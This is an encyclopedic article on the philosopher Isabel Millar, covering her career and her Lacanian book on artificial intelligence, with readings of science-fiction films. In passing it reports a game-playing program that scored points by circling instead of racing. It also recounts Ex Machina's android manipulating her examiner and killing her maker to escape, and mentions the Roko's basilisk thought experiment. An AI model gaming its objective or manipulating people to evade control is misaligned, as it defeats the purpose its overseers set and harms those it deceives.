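# Isabel Millar: career and writing on psychoanalysis and artificial intelligence

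## Education and the route to artificial intelligence, to 2020

Isabel Millar is a London philosopher and psychoanalytic theorist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), drawing on Jacques Lacan (1901–1981), the French psychoanalyst who reread Freud through linguistics, anthropology and philosophy. Her best-known book is *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and she is now a professor at the Global Centre for Advanced Studies, according to *Isabel Millar*, her speaker's biography for Berlin Science Week. Lacan is relevant to AI because he denied that a human being is fundamentally a thing that thinks and knows itself, which is roughly what people picture when they imagine a machine with human intelligence.

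### Training and early work

Millar took a BA in philosophy at the University of Sussex and an MA in psychosocial studies, which combines psychoanalysis and social science, at Birkbeck, University of London. Her master's degree focused on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Michel Foucault and on biopolitics, Foucault's term for government that manages the bodies and lives of a population. She described this period to Am Johal in *Artificial Intelligence, Sexbots and Patipolitics*, an October 2021 episode of Simon Fraser University's podcast Below the Radar. She then did her doctorate at Kingston University under Scott Wilson and Hager Weslati.

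Artificial intelligence entered Millar's doctoral research late. In July 2016, *First university secular adviser seeks ‘robust debate’*, in Times Higher Education, described the research as philosophy, psychoanalysis and political theory. The London Graduate School's profile *Isabel Millar*, from about the same time, lists political subjectivity and "the changing nature of the social bond" as themes and does not mention machines. That year she presented a paper, "The Subject of Ordinary Psychosis", at a joint conference of the Society for European Philosophy and the Forum for European Philosophy.

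Ordinary psychosis is a term from Jacques-Alain Miller, Lacan's son-in-law and the editor of his seminars. Lacanian clinicians had long sorted patients into neurotics and psychotics, with nothing in between. Vanderveken explains in *Development 1/2* that Miller coined the term because many patients, sometimes even after years of analysis, fitted neither a classic neurosis nor an openly triggered psychosis. In *A Culture of Psychosis*, Neill takes "ordinary" to mean asymptomatic. Millar made a much broader claim in December 2021, when she told Luke Robert Mason in FUTURES Podcast's *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence w/ Isabel Millar* that psychosis is now closer to the general human condition and neurosis is the less usual case. The clinical problem Miller addressed shows that the old categories didn't fit many patients, but it doesn't establish Millar's claim about people in general.

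In July 2016, while she was still a student, the University of Westminster appointed her its secular adviser, a job that drew more press than her research. The British Humanist Association, which had trained and accredited her, described the post as the first paid one of its kind at a British university in *National first as University of Westminster appoints paid Secular Adviser* (2016). She worked three days a week in the university's Faith and Spirituality team, offering pastoral support to people without a religion, but she was reluctant to call herself a "humanist chaplain" and put more weight on staff training and public debate. She told Times Higher Education that speakers with offensive views could come if they argued coherently and shared a panel with an opponent. The secularist campaigner Maryam Namazie did not welcome the post. She told Ali, in *Westminster University achieves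 national first by hiring first-ever paid secular adviser* (2016), that student care should already be secular and that the appointment was news only because religion had encroached so far on universities.

Millar's 2018 article *Black Mirror*, named after Charlie Brooker's television series, is the first sign of her later work. In it she treats AI as a lathouse, Lacan's word for an object made by science and technology that captures enjoyment. By 2019 her thesis had a working title, "Extimacy: Sex-Bots between Fantasy and Ontology", which appears in the notes to the Rendering Unconscious Podcast's *RU21*. Extimacy is Lacan's word for something both inside and outside a person. Language is an example, because a child learns it from other people and then thinks its most private thoughts in it. That October, Millar spoke on "Extimacy in the Age of the Sex-Bot" at the Courtauld's *Imagining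 the Apocalypse*, an art-history conference in London.

The same podcast notes describe her as a comedy screenwriter, but it is hard to establish what she wrote. British Comedy Guide's *Isabelle Millar*, which misspells her first name, lists no scripts and only one credit, as a guest on *Frankie Boyle's New World Order* in 2020.

Kingston's research record dates Millar's doctoral thesis, *The psychoanalysis of artificial intelligence*, to October 2020, and the university's repository also lists it as Millar (2020). The guest biography published with Johal's (2021) interview dates the doctorate to 2021, the year her book came out. This report uses Kingston's date because Kingston awarded the degree. Kingston calls the degree a "Doctor of Philosophy", while Birkbeck's event page, *Pluribus natality and AI*, calls it a "PhD in Philosophy and Psychoanalysis", which describes what she studied.

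### From biopolitics to Lacan

Millar began her doctorate as a reader of Foucault and of Giorgio Agamben, the Italian philosopher who extended Foucault's work on how life is governed. She wanted to know what was happening to the human subject amid new technologies. That led her to posthumanism, a body of writing that rejects the idea of human beings as separate and self-governing. Much of it, she told Below the Radar, drew heavily on Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari.

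In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari argued that desire produces connections, such as those between a mouth and a breast, a hand and a tool, or a worker and a factory, rather than arising from a lack. On this view, a person looking at a phone is a set of connections between eye, thumb, screen, feed and advertiser, and a theorist need not look for an inner self behind them. This approach suits systems that no single person controls, and it doesn't reduce machines to poor copies of humans. Millar found interesting things in Deleuzian literature, and her own position retains a trace of it. She told FUTURES Podcast that the robots in films distract from forms of thinking that already occur in networks without a humanlike body, a view that a Deleuzian could share.

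Millar objected that theorists had taken up the Deleuzian approach too quickly and forgotten language, speech, the body and enjoyment, which Lacan had put at the centre. In the interview she criticises this omission but does not try to refute the approach. A Deleuzian would answer that the approach leaves out lack deliberately, because explaining desire by something missing makes people look permanently deficient. The two sides disagree about whether the list of couplings leaves anything about the person with the phone unexplained. Millar remarked to Johal that people know the device is bad for them and want to smash it against the wall. They keep using it anyway, and a Lacanian thinks that this needs explaining and that four ideas help.

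Enjoyment (*jouissance*) is a bodily satisfaction that goes beyond pleasure and can also be suffering. Examples include scratching an insect bite until it bleeds and using a phone at two in the morning.

Lacan's subject appears only in speech, and an unconscious that it does not control divides it. It is not an owner of these habits who directs them from inside. When a host means to tell late guests "how nice that you're here" but says "how nice that you're leaving", the host has spoken, but it isn't obvious who wanted to say that. Millar argues that as soon as people say "I am this person", they become separate from the "I" that is speaking.

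Object a is Lacan's name for the missing object that causes desire and that no actual thing can supply. A man saves for months for a particular coat, wears it for a week and starts looking at another one, not because the coat has a fault but because it never had what he wanted. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek describes object a as both a surplus over every definite object and a lack. His description appears in his abstract for Psychoanalytische Perspectieven's *Vol 36 (2) 2018*, the issue that carried Millar's article on *Black Mirror*. Both terms fit the example well enough, since the man expected something more than a coat and found it missing when the coat arrived.

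The last idea, the non-existent sexual relation, is Lacan's claim that no formula makes the two sexual positions fit together as complements. He did not deny that people have sex. In a couple, for example, one partner may show love by repairing things around the house while the other waits to hear it said. Both give generously, but neither gives what the other is looking for. Masculine and feminine are here positions in language, and men and women can occupy either. In Singularity Radio's *Sex, Film, and the Psychoanalysis of AI*, Millar described them as two failed attempts to become whole, not as the two halves of a pair.

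### Early and late Lacan

Other writers had connected Lacan with computers before Millar, but they mostly used his early work. In the 1950s he lectured on cybernetics, then a new science of control and communication in machines and living things.

Suppose someone tosses a coin many times, writes + or − for each throw, and then reads the throws in overlapping groups of three. Each group is coded 1 for three of a kind (+++ or −−−), 3 for strict alternation (+−+ or −+−), and 2 for anything else. The throws are random, but a 3 can never directly follow a 1. After +++, for example, the next group must begin with ++, so it is either +++ (a 1) or ++− (a 2). A run of 2s that follows a 1 leads to a 3 if its length is odd and back to a 1 if its length is even. These rules come from the notation, not the coin. Lacan thought the unconscious worked in much this way, as symbols that combine under laws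 the speaker neither chose nor knows, which is why he said it is "structured like a language".

In his later teaching, Lacan turned to the body and to the sounds, puns and babble in speech that carry no message. He called this side of speech *lalangue*, running together the French for "the language". In *How Lalangue affects the Body*, Litten explains Miller's contrast between language and *lalangue*. At the level of language, the unconscious is a hypothesis and depends on the big Other, Lacan's name for the order of language, rules and assumed authority that speech addresses. At the level of *lalangue*, it is closer to a know-how with enjoyment. A man of forty may blush at a nonsense name his mother used for him, though no rule of grammar explains why. Miller calls a human being described this way the speaking body.

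Millar chose the late Lacan because, she told Johal, the mismatch at the heart of the non-existent sexual relation becomes important when AI is compared with human intelligence. There is also a simpler reason, though she doesn't put it this way. A computer can play the coin game as well as anyone, so if the unconscious were only a game of that kind, a machine might already have one, and psychoanalysis would have little to add to computer science. Tying the unconscious to a body that enjoys makes it possible to ask whether a machine enjoys, which Millar asks in her thesis instead of whether it can think.

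Her contact with clinicians also led her towards artificial intelligence. She told Singularity Radio that she was learning alongside them while they revised their diagnostic categories for contemporary patients, and that she wanted to combine those revisions with philosophical writing on technology and simulation. She told Below the Radar that she worked unsystematically, starting from films and moving towards the concepts. She credits her supervisors with letting her ignore the boundaries between disciplines.

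The drawback of this choice is that the speaking body rests on clinical testimony and the interpretation of difficult texts, while anyone can check the coin game with a pencil. Millar did not give up the early Lacan altogether. In December 2021, after the book came out, she told FUTURES Podcast that the material of psychoanalysis is language and nothing else. Her preference for the late work is probably a matter of emphasis.

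### The complaint about entrepreneurs

Millar was originally moved to write the book partly by irritation at who gets to describe the future. She told Johal that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a merger of human and machine intelligence, were defining the coming decades, and that they did not seem to her "the best-qualified people to think about what's good for humans". She said Kurzweil's books show little knowledge of the critical history of human thought and never mention sexuality. She made a similar case on Singularity Radio, the podcast of an organisation Kurzweil co-founded.

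Millar makes two complaints about Musk, one about his power and one about his ignorance. In the FUTURES Podcast interview, Mason said that Musk has a rare ability to announce a future and bring it about, and asked why he is the wrong person to do so. Millar granted that he has this talent, but replied that any one person would be the wrong person and that only capitalism makes such a figure possible. This argument would hold even if Musk had read Lacan, so it is stronger than the one about his qualifications.

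The charge of ignorance is easier to dispute. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) discusses sex with virtual partners, so the remark about sexuality is true only in the psychoanalytic sense of the word, which may well be the one Millar meant. In that sense, sexuality is a problem without a solution rather than an activity that technology might improve. Philosophers have also engaged with AI. By the early 1970s, Hubert Dreyfus was drawing on Heidegger and ideas about the living body to criticise AI research. Millar's more careful claim is that the philosophers close to AI come mostly from the analytic tradition, which is comfortable with the mathematical sciences and less interested in bodies and reproduction.

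### Remaining a theorist

Millar does not practise as a psychoanalyst. She began her own analysis during the doctorate, out of what she called "due diligence", but did not continue. She told Johal that she was already surrounded by Lacanian theory all day, and that analysis on top of a PhD was a lot to cope with. She also did not want the institutional business of being an analyst, and she thought that to be critical of Lacan, as a philosopher should be, she had "to not have a master". She added that some people manage to be both clinician and theorist, that their work is essential, and that she was speaking of her choice "at this stage".

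Lacanians could turn the last reason, independence from a master, against Millar. In their tradition a person becomes an analyst by undergoing analysis, and many would say that this is also the only way to learn what the unconscious is. On that view, a theorist who stays independent of a master has no direct acquaintance with her subject. Millar has a partial answer, since she told FUTURES Podcast that she had "trained within the arena of clinical psychoanalysis", although she named no course or institute.

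## The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence, 2020 to 2021

Millar's doctoral thesis and the book that Palgrave published from it in 2021 have the same title and structure. Part I has three chapters, "The Stupidity of Intelligence", "The Artificial Object" and "The Sexual Abyss", which explain how a psychoanalysis of AI would differ from a philosophy of AI. Part II uses a science-fiction film to work through each of Immanuel Kant's questions about knowledge, duty and hope. In her thesis abstract, Millar writes that philosophers and critical theorists of AI have neglected enjoyment, and proposes replacing the question "can it think?" with "does it enjoy?"

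### Intelligence and stupidity

Millar starts with the concept of intelligence itself, which many discussions of AI take as given when they ask whether a machine could have it. She draws on *Morphing Intelligence* by the French philosopher Catherine Malabou, who traces how the concept has changed with scientific paradigms and political interests. For example, Alfred Binet devised his 1905 test, the forerunner of IQ tests, to find French schoolchildren who needed extra teaching, and within fifteen years American psychologists were using tests derived from it to rank immigrants and army recruits. Anyone who predicts a machine "more intelligent than us" therefore has to say which idea of intelligence they mean.

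Freud thought that science had dealt human self-love three blows: Copernicus moved the earth from the centre, Darwin put humans among the animals, and psychoanalysis showed that people are not masters of their own minds. Millar told Below the Radar that Malabou counts AI as a fourth and wants philosophers to take it seriously. Millar agrees but thinks they need psychoanalysis to do so, because intelligence already contains a kind of stupidity, by which she means that people can never be aware of everything they know.

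On FUTURES Podcast, she illustrated the point with Plato's *Meno*. Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry to double the area of a square with sides of two feet. The boy doubles the sides, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, then tries three feet, which gives nine. After more questions, he sees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Plato concluded that the boy had known this all along. Lacan, following the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, saw a master extracting know-how the slave didn't know he had and turning it into theory for the master's use.

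Millar said she would be surprised if many people in AI knew the Greek distinction between *episteme* (theoretical knowledge) and *techne* (practical know-how). AI engineers had already met the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they interviewed doctors and geologists to turn their skill into rules for expert systems and found that the experts couldn't state much of what they knew. The distinction by itself therefore adds little. Psychoanalysis adds the stronger claim that some of this ignorance is permanent. An engineer might recover a geologist's unspoken skill with enough examples, but Lacan's blind spot comes from speaking at all, so no amount of data would remove it.

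### AI as a lathouse

The second step concerns what kind of object AI is. Lacanians writing about technology and capitalism often use object a to explain why people keep buying gadgets that don't satisfy them. Millar accepts this explanation, which applies equally well to other goods such as coats, but thinks it is too obvious to need psychoanalysis.

Millar turns instead to the lathouse, which Lacan introduced in his seminar of 1969–70 and hardly developed. Unlike object a, which belongs to the structure of desire, a lathouse is an actual product of science and acts on the drives. In Lacan, a drive circles around an object such as the voice or the gaze and gets its satisfaction from the circling. A synthetic voice left talking at night for company already satisfies something in the listener, who need not be looking for a better voice. Its makers can adjust its warmth and pauses. Millar told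 Below the Radar that science and technology can now interfere with the drives at a more basic level than before.

Millar preferred the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's account, in which the human body and brain evolved together with tools, and technology is both poison and cure. She wanted to avoid a story in which people have suddenly turned into cyborgs.

A philosopher can use the idea of the lathouse to ask what AI does to people's bodies without first deciding whether the machine has a mind. But the idea is more Millar's than Lacan's. In the seminar, Lacan tells his audience to think of the little objects a behind every shop window as lathouses, so he doesn't separate the lathouse from the object a as she does. She described her version to Below the Radar as her own "understanding or development of the term".

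Lacan's example of shop windows also raises the worry that any gadget would count as a lathouse. Millar's best answer is in her 2018 article, *Black Mirror from Lacan's Lathouse to Miller's Speaking Body*, which takes up his description of the lathouse as not quite being and not quite the Other. Neither a vacuum cleaner nor a talking machine is a living being, but people address only the talking machine and expect a reply. It answers them from somewhere between a thing and the big Other.

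### Sexuality and the sexbot

The third step is that AI inherits the problem of sexuality. To imagine a humanlike machine, people have to imagine what it would want from them and what they would want from it. They have no formula for what they want from one another, so they can't give the machine one.

Steven Parton, the host of Singularity Radio, asked whether engineers could program an embodied AI to ignore such matters. "Of course we can," Millar replied, adding that people were already doing it. This is a large concession, because a chess program or a warehouse robot apparently inherits nothing of the kind, and the claim holds only for machines that people imagine as someone. When Mason compared sexless robots to castrated slaves, she answered that a castrated person is still a sexual being. That is true of a person, who already speaks and desires, but it doesn't show that a machine built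 without sex is a sexual being.

Millar calls the artificial someone the sexbot. She told Below the Radar that she meant a conceptual figure like the hosts in the television series *Westworld*, whom guests can abuse one day and technicians can reset for the next. She did not mean the "perfunctory rubber dolls" that people might call sexbots. She told FUTURES Podcast that the politics of real sex robots was not her area, but other Lacanians have taken up the subject. Robophilosophy's *New Perspectives on Queering Sex Robots* describes an article that combines queer Lacanian theory with a criticism of the stereotyped femininity of current models.

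### *Ex Machina*: what can I know?

Kant asked what he could know, what he should do and what he might hope for, and later added a fourth question, "what is man?", to which he thought the others led. In *Television*, a 1974 broadcast, Jacques-Alain Miller put the first three to Lacan. As Millar retells it, Lacan replied that an analyst's job was to put the subject in a position to answer them, not to answer them himself. He did give the second an answer of sorts, an ethic of speaking well. Millar uses the films in the same spirit, to change what each question means.

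Millar turns "what can I know?" into a question about sexual position, "am I a man or a woman?" She finds this question in the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to pass for the woman. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Scholars still dispute whether he wanted the machine to imitate a woman or just a human being, and most later versions of the test leave gender out.

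Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) brings it back. Caleb, a young programmer, wins a visit to the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who asks him to test an AI called Ava. Caleb can see the machinery in her body from the start. Nathan says she would easily pass if she were hidden, but he wants to know whether Caleb will feel she is conscious even though he knows she is a machine. Caleb and Ava talk through glass over several days. At first Caleb asks the questions, but soon Ava asks whether he is attracted to her, and she puts on a dress and a wig that cover the machinery. During a power cut she warns him not to trust Nathan. By the end Caleb is in love with her and has arranged her escape.

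Caleb is trying to find out whether Ava has a mind, but he has no way to measure one. He has only a growing sense that she wants something from him that he can't identify. He takes this as proof that someone is there, and for him that someone is a woman who may want him. Millar told Below the Radar that Ava has to convince him of her femininity in order to convince him of her humanity, and that the two become the same thing "in this interaction".

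She connects this to Lacan's remark that "Woman doesn't exist". He meant that the idea of Woman, as opposed to actual women, is a construction of language that the masculine position requires. Caleb believes he is discovering Ava, but his questions help make her into the woman he is looking for. The plot supports this reading, since Nathan later admits he designed her face from Caleb's pornography searches.

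Nathan also says that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to get out, and he lists sexuality, imagination and manipulation among her means. This suggests a simpler reading, in which Ava passes a test of planning and uses femininity because her examiner is a lonely heterosexual man. With another examiner, she might have used pity or money. Millar's phrase "in this interaction" allows for this reading, and the film supports a claim about this one interaction better than a general claim about humanity and femininity.

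Ava then kills Nathan with the help of another of his androids, locks Caleb in and walks out. Millar told Singularity Radio that Caleb and Ava have changed places, and that he is now in the position of the captive robot. He has learned a good deal about his own desire but almost nothing about hers. The one hint of her desire comes when she smiles on her way out, with nobody left to persuade.

In cléo, *Can I Fuck This?* also treats penetrability as part of *Ex Machina*'s Turing test. *Deconstructing Ex Machina (2014)* (2024) examines how patriarchal desire shapes the film's female AIs. Millar thinks a charge of sexism, even if fair, misses the more interesting reversal between the two characters.

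### *Ghost in the Shell*: what should I do?

The table of contents of Millar's book lists the chapter on ethics as "Patipolitics: From Sade to Killian". The name Killian points to Mira Killian, a character in the 2017 live-action film *Ghost in the Shell*. A company has put her brain into a manufactured body that technicians can repair after almost any injury.

Millar's discussion of the Marquis de Sade draws on Lacan's essay "Kant with Sade". Kant held that people should act from duty, regardless of anyone's pleasure or comfort, and only on principles that could hold for everybody. Lacan drew from Sade's novels a rule that anyone may enjoy anyone else's body without limit. The rule applies to everybody and disregards everyone's comfort, so it uncomfortably resembles a Kantian law. Sade's libertines need victims who survive every torture so the enjoyment can continue. Science fiction supplies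 such victims, and Millar says this "unkillable body" is very often female.

A Kantian would object that Kant also forbade treating humanity merely as a means, which rules out Sade's rule. But a sexbot's owner can claim that it has no humanity to mistreat. Killian is a poor example of this because she has a human brain and a human past, so hurting her is wrong by ordinary standards. The hosts in *Westworld* are a better example for Millar's question. Parton asked whether abusing robots might spare real women. Millar was inclined to say no, though she added that owners would probably treat their robots better than women because repairs cost money.

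Millar finds the same body, one that can suffer and never die, in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. It imagines a future AI that punishes everyone who foresaw it and did not help build it, if necessary by torturing simulated copies of them. Here the body is the human's, and the machine does the torturing. Millar compares the idea to Anselm's proof of God, which argues from the definition of a greatest conceivable being, and to Pascal's wager. The wager is the better comparison, because the basilisk works by fear of punishment.

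### *Blade Runner 2049*: what may I hope for?

In Denis Villeneuve's 2017 film, K is a replicant, a manufactured human, whose job is to hunt other replicants. He finds the bones of one who died in childbirth, though replicants were thought unable to bear children. When he learns that his childhood memory of a wooden horse is of a real event, he begins to believe he is her missing child, but he is wrong, and the memory is somebody else's.

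Millar told Below the Radar that the old question of these films, "am I a human?", becomes "was I born?" and "do I have a mother?" A manufacturer can give a replicant a specification, but a child has none and has to guess what its parents wanted from it. K's hopes change completely after he finds the bones, though his body is the same.

The film also complicates Millar's contrast between birth and manufacture. K's hope depends on his false belief that he had a mother. If a false belief is enough, a manufactured being with suitable memories can have the same question about its origin as anyone else, and actual birth matters less than Millar suggests.

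### "Does it enjoy?"

All three films show what writers and audiences imagine about AI, which is weaker evidence about the systems engineers build. The choice of films also matters, because a theorist who began with HAL 9000, the bodiless computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would probably not have made the sexbot the central figure. Millar replied to Singularity Radio that AI "only ever came from sci fi". That is an exaggeration, since Turing's work came out of mathematical logic, but stories have influenced what engineers want to build. Her better defence is that films suggest new questions, which is also why she values *Arrival*, a film about a linguist and an alien language that has no AI in its plot.

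It is also unclear whether "does it enjoy?" is about the machine at all. When people fantasise about artificial beings, Millar told Singularity Radio, "we're talking about ourselves most of the time". She added that she was less interested in the development of AI than in what it makes people think about. Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, place her among the writers who ask what AI reveals about "us". If her question is about people, it can't replace Turing's, which was about the machine. A study of users' fantasies would also be of little help to someone who needs to know whether a system can be harmed.

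Taken literally, the question seems to require a machine with a body. APsA's *Questioning Artificial Intelligence in Psychoanalysis* points out that people and language models both learn to speak from examples of other people's speech. Language alone therefore wouldn't exclude the models, but Lacan's late concept of the speaking body does. If the question is about users, only the user needs a body. The keywords of Millar's thesis include *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with an operating system that is only a voice.

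The interviews also give no test for enjoyment, so the test has to come from the concept itself. A machine's statements would not be enough, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce complaints and declarations of pleasure whether or not it feels anything. Behaviour is harder to judge. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles hitting the same targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, and still scored higher than human players. The circling closely resembles enjoyment in Lacan's sense, a repetition that has lost its purpose and damages the one who repeats, but it did the program no harm, because the program's only goal was the score. The person scratching an insect bite, by contrast, is both satisfied and hurt. To conclude that a machine enjoys, a Lacanian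 would need to find that conflict in it, along with a body in which it suffers the conflict.

The case that AI does not enjoy is easier to make. Black and Johanssen argue that what forms a human subject, including birth into a world of language, early relationships and repression, does not apply to AI. The question is worded "does it enjoy?" in Millar's thesis and "Can it enjoy?" in the publisher's description of her book. The difference matters because Black and Johanssen's argument counts strongly against enjoyment in the systems they discuss, but doesn't prove that no artificial being could ever enjoy.

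### Reception

The warmest praise for the book appears on the publisher's page. The philosopher Alenka Zupančič calls it "both extremely timely and timeless", Lorenzo Chiesa commends its "long-overdue questions", and Todd McGowan thinks any engagement with AI should start by asking "does it enjoy?" Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and all three writers work on Lacan. Millar's thesis lists Zupančič and Chiesa among its keywords, so she was drawing on two of the people who recommended her book.

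Independent reviews appeared in psychoanalytic journals. *Siri, What is Psychoanalysis?* (Burnham, 2022), in *Psychoanalysis, Culture & Society*, reviewed the book together with *Event Horizon*, a study of sexuality and online culture by Bonni Rambatan and Jacob Johanssen. Burton (2023) gave Millar's book its own nine-page review in *Modern Psychoanalysis*. Millar told Below the Radar that she had also heard from readers outside universities. The hardback's price of $143.99 was probably an obstacle for such readers, but the thesis is available online, and Kingston has recorded 524 downloads.

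Later writers have mostly cited the book as an example of its kind. Chapman (2025), in *Artificial Analysis?*, calls it a "good and recent example" of using psychoanalytic theory to understand AI, then turns to whether a machine could replace an analyst. Karlson-Carp, in *Prosthetic Desirer*, engages more directly with the argument, crediting Millar with discussing the sexbot at length and describing it as a fantasy of an endlessly available other who wants only what the user wants. But Karlson-Carp argues that much of AI's appeal lies in a different fantasy, in which the machine does the wanting for the user. A sexbot's user still has to want something from it. Karlson-Carp's example is an advertisement for an AI assistant that decides whether its owner should brush their teeth, fold the clothes or make breakfast first.

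## Posts, teaching and public work since 2021

Since her doctorate, Millar has held research posts at two British universities and taught at the Global Centre for Advanced Studies (GCAS), a small college that does much of its teaching online. Most of the evidence for this part of her career comes from speaker biographies, which speakers often supply themselves and organisers rarely date, so a biography can still list a post years after it ended.

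### Academic posts

In December 2021, FUTURES Podcast introduced Millar as a research fellow at the University of Kent's Centre for Critical Thought. Rendering Unconscious Podcast listed the same post around the time her book came out. In 2023, the philosophy and music festival HowTheLightGetsIn described her, in *Humans are very complicated things and very delicate things*, as an associate researcher at Newcastle University and "Research Fellow and Faculty" at GCAS, and did not mention Kent. The Kent fellowship had probably ended by then, although short biographies sometimes omit current posts.

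The Newcastle post seems to have lasted longer. The notes to an Audible podcast about *Ex Machina* list her in the university's philosophy department, and Birkbeck's online biography of her still gave Newcastle as a current affiliation in May 2026. British universities use titles like "research fellow" and "associate researcher" for both salaried staff and unpaid visitors, and it isn't clear which she was at either place. Lorenzo Chiesa, who praised her book, also works at Newcastle, but there is no sign that the two have written or taught together.

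She rose from research fellow to professor at GCAS some time after the 2023 festival. The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain gives the fullest version of her title, "Professor of Philosophy and Psychoanalysis", in its announcement of a *London Branch Symposium* on a 2025 book. Berlin Science Week also calls her a professor, while Birkbeck says only that she "teaches at" GCAS, which fits either rank. The title is probably a rank rather than a chair with a single holder, since the college's founder, Creston Davis, has also used it.

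Birkbeck's biography of Millar also says that she co-founded the Institute of Symbolic Exchange. The name recalls *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) by the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. The biography is the only evidence for the institute, and what it does is unknown.

### The Global Centre for Advanced Studies

Davis taught philosophy and religion at Rollins College in Florida. He resigned soon after the college promoted him to associate professor, and at 42 he withdrew all his retirement savings. In 2013, Truthout reported, he and about a hundred other intellectuals founded GCAS as a nonprofit school that would not leave its students in debt. The school began in the United States. Its partnership with a European university, Alma Mater Europaea, ended in 2017 after a disagreement about charging tuition. Davis and a colleague then set up a company in Dublin, which is owned by staff,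 graduates and financial supporters.

Other universities and employers may not recognise degrees from a new college like GCAS, so GCAS joined Woolf, a private institution in Malta that accredits many small colleges. The World Higher Education Database gives 2018 as Woolf's founding date. In September 2019, Malta's higher education authority licensed Woolf to grant degrees up to the doctorate, but not to call itself a "university", which is a reserved term. According to Woolf's *Global Center for Advanced Studies*, GCAS manages its own students and teachers but has to meet the standards attached to Woolf's licence. Its accredited courses carry European credits, which students can ask other institutions to count towards a degree.

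GCAS gained accreditation for its degrees in stages. Viktória Szilvási, a former GCAS student, recalls in *Global Center for Advanced Studies scales enrollment by 230%*, a promotional piece by Woolf, that only the philosophy degree was accredited when she joined. The PhD in humanities followed, and then the master's degrees, including the one in psychoanalysis. Before that, GCAS graduates left with unaccredited degrees. Woolf reports enrollment growth of 230% in the title and 200% in the text, but the rise it describes, from 80 students to 170, is about 113%.

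Millar is therefore a professor at a college with perhaps two hundred degree students. A British reader is likely to take "professor" to mean something else, usually the top grade at a large university with a formal promotion procedure, which is a reason to name the institution along with the title. Naming it isn't a judgement on her teaching or on her colleagues, who include established writers such as the Italian philosopher Franco Berardi.

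### Teaching

Millar has taught on the Certificate in Psychoanalysis, a programme of GCAS's Institute of Psychoanalysis. In an undated episode of the Rendering Unconscious Podcast, she and four colleagues discussed their work and the classes they were giving. The host, the psychoanalyst Vanessa Sinclair, also taught on the programme. The episode notes don't name Millar's class, and nothing else establishes its subject. Her book is a likely subject, but this is a guess.

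Her colleagues came to psychoanalysis from different fields. Bracha Ettinger is a painter and psychoanalyst whose theory of the subject starts from the relation between a mother and the child she is carrying, before they are two separate people. Julie Reshe, a philosopher, distrusts the idea that therapy should make people happy or whole. Helen Rollins is a filmmaker who writes about cinema and psychoanalysis, and Davis came from the study of religion. Millar, who has no clinical practice, was not unusual in teaching psychoanalysis as a theorist. A student could learn a good deal about Lacan from them, but learning to treat patients requires separate training.

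Woolf's September 2025 list of GCAS teachers did not include Millar, probably because it covered only some of the staff, perhaps those responsible for accredited courses. The list also left out Ettinger, Reshe and Rollins, and Birkbeck still described Millar as teaching at GCAS the following spring.

### Chapters and joint projects

Since her doctorate, Millar's shorter publications have mostly been contributions to other people's collections. In 2021, the year her book came out, she published a chapter in *Lacanian Perspectives on Blade Runner 2049*, edited by Calum Neill. The chapter is about the primal scene, Freud's term for a child's memory or fantasy of its parents having sex. The idea suits the film because K, its replicant hero, is trying to imagine the sexual act by which he thinks he was conceived. The chapter relates to the third film reading in her book.

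In 2021 FUTURES Podcast described Millar as one of fifty thinkers writing for *Manifesto: A Struggle of Universalities*, edited by Nicol A. Barria-Asenjo and Slavoj Žižek. No book seems to have appeared under that title. The same two editors, with Brian Willems, later published *Global Manifestos for the Twenty-First Century* with Routledge, and one of its four parts is headed "Struggle of Universalities", so it is very probably the same book renamed. It has 38 numbered pieces, including a foreword by the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. Millar's piece, "The Patipolitical Body", takes its title from patipolitics, her term for the political government of enjoyment and suffering.

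The book's fifty contributors did not agree on a common programme. The editors wanted a "manifesto of contradictions" and left the disagreements between chapters in place, and David Pavón-Cuéllar's epilogue calls the manifestos "irreconcilable". Millar didn't write anything jointly with Žižek, who co-edited the book and wrote his own chapter, and her chapter doesn't commit her to any of his politics.

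Her part in *Chimeras*, a glossary of AI edited by Ilan Manouach and Anna Engelhardt, was smaller still. The Onassis Foundation published the 536-page book in April 2022. Manouach counts 150 contributors, an average of fewer than four pages each. In biology, a chimera is an organism with cells from two or more genetic sources. The editors similarly wanted to take apart the words "artificial" and "intelligence" and recombine them as "synthetic cognition". Contributors approached this from disability studies, feminism, decolonial thought and research on other species, among other fields. Millar is listed as a contributor, but it is harder to establish which entry she wrote.

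The glossary and Millar's book both start from a suspicion of the word "intelligence". The glossary's editors, Manouach and Engelhardt, wanted to widen the idea of cognition to include many things besides human thought, whereas Millar, one of its 150 authors, narrows the inquiry to speech, sexuality and the body.

The London symposium was about *The Lacanian Teacher* (2025), by Nick Stock and Nick Peim, and Millar took part as a discussant in conversation with both of them. Stock taught English for thirteen years before he became a postdoctoral researcher at Birmingham, where Peim lectured in education. Peim is now writing a book on Catherine Malabou, whose work Millar also drew on.

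The organisers promised a discussion of teachers' enjoyment, which in the Lacanian sense is different from liking the job. A teacher might complain about marking until midnight but feel guilty on any evening without it. A lighter workload would remove the complaint, but also something the teacher gets from the marking. Millar's question "does it enjoy?" is easier to ask about a teacher than about a machine, because nobody doubts that a teacher has a body and can suffer. But it is hard to tell enjoyment from ordinary overwork, since a teacher with 150 essays and a deadline will also be up at midnight, for reasons that can be explained without Lacan.

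### Festivals, broadcasts and translations

Millar has reached audiences outside universities mainly through festivals and podcasts. HowTheLightGetsIn booked her for its event at Hay-on-Wye. The Institute of Art and Ideas, which runs the festival, also interviewed her for its podcast, Philosophy for Our Times, about the assumptions about thinking, knowledge and consciousness behind AI.

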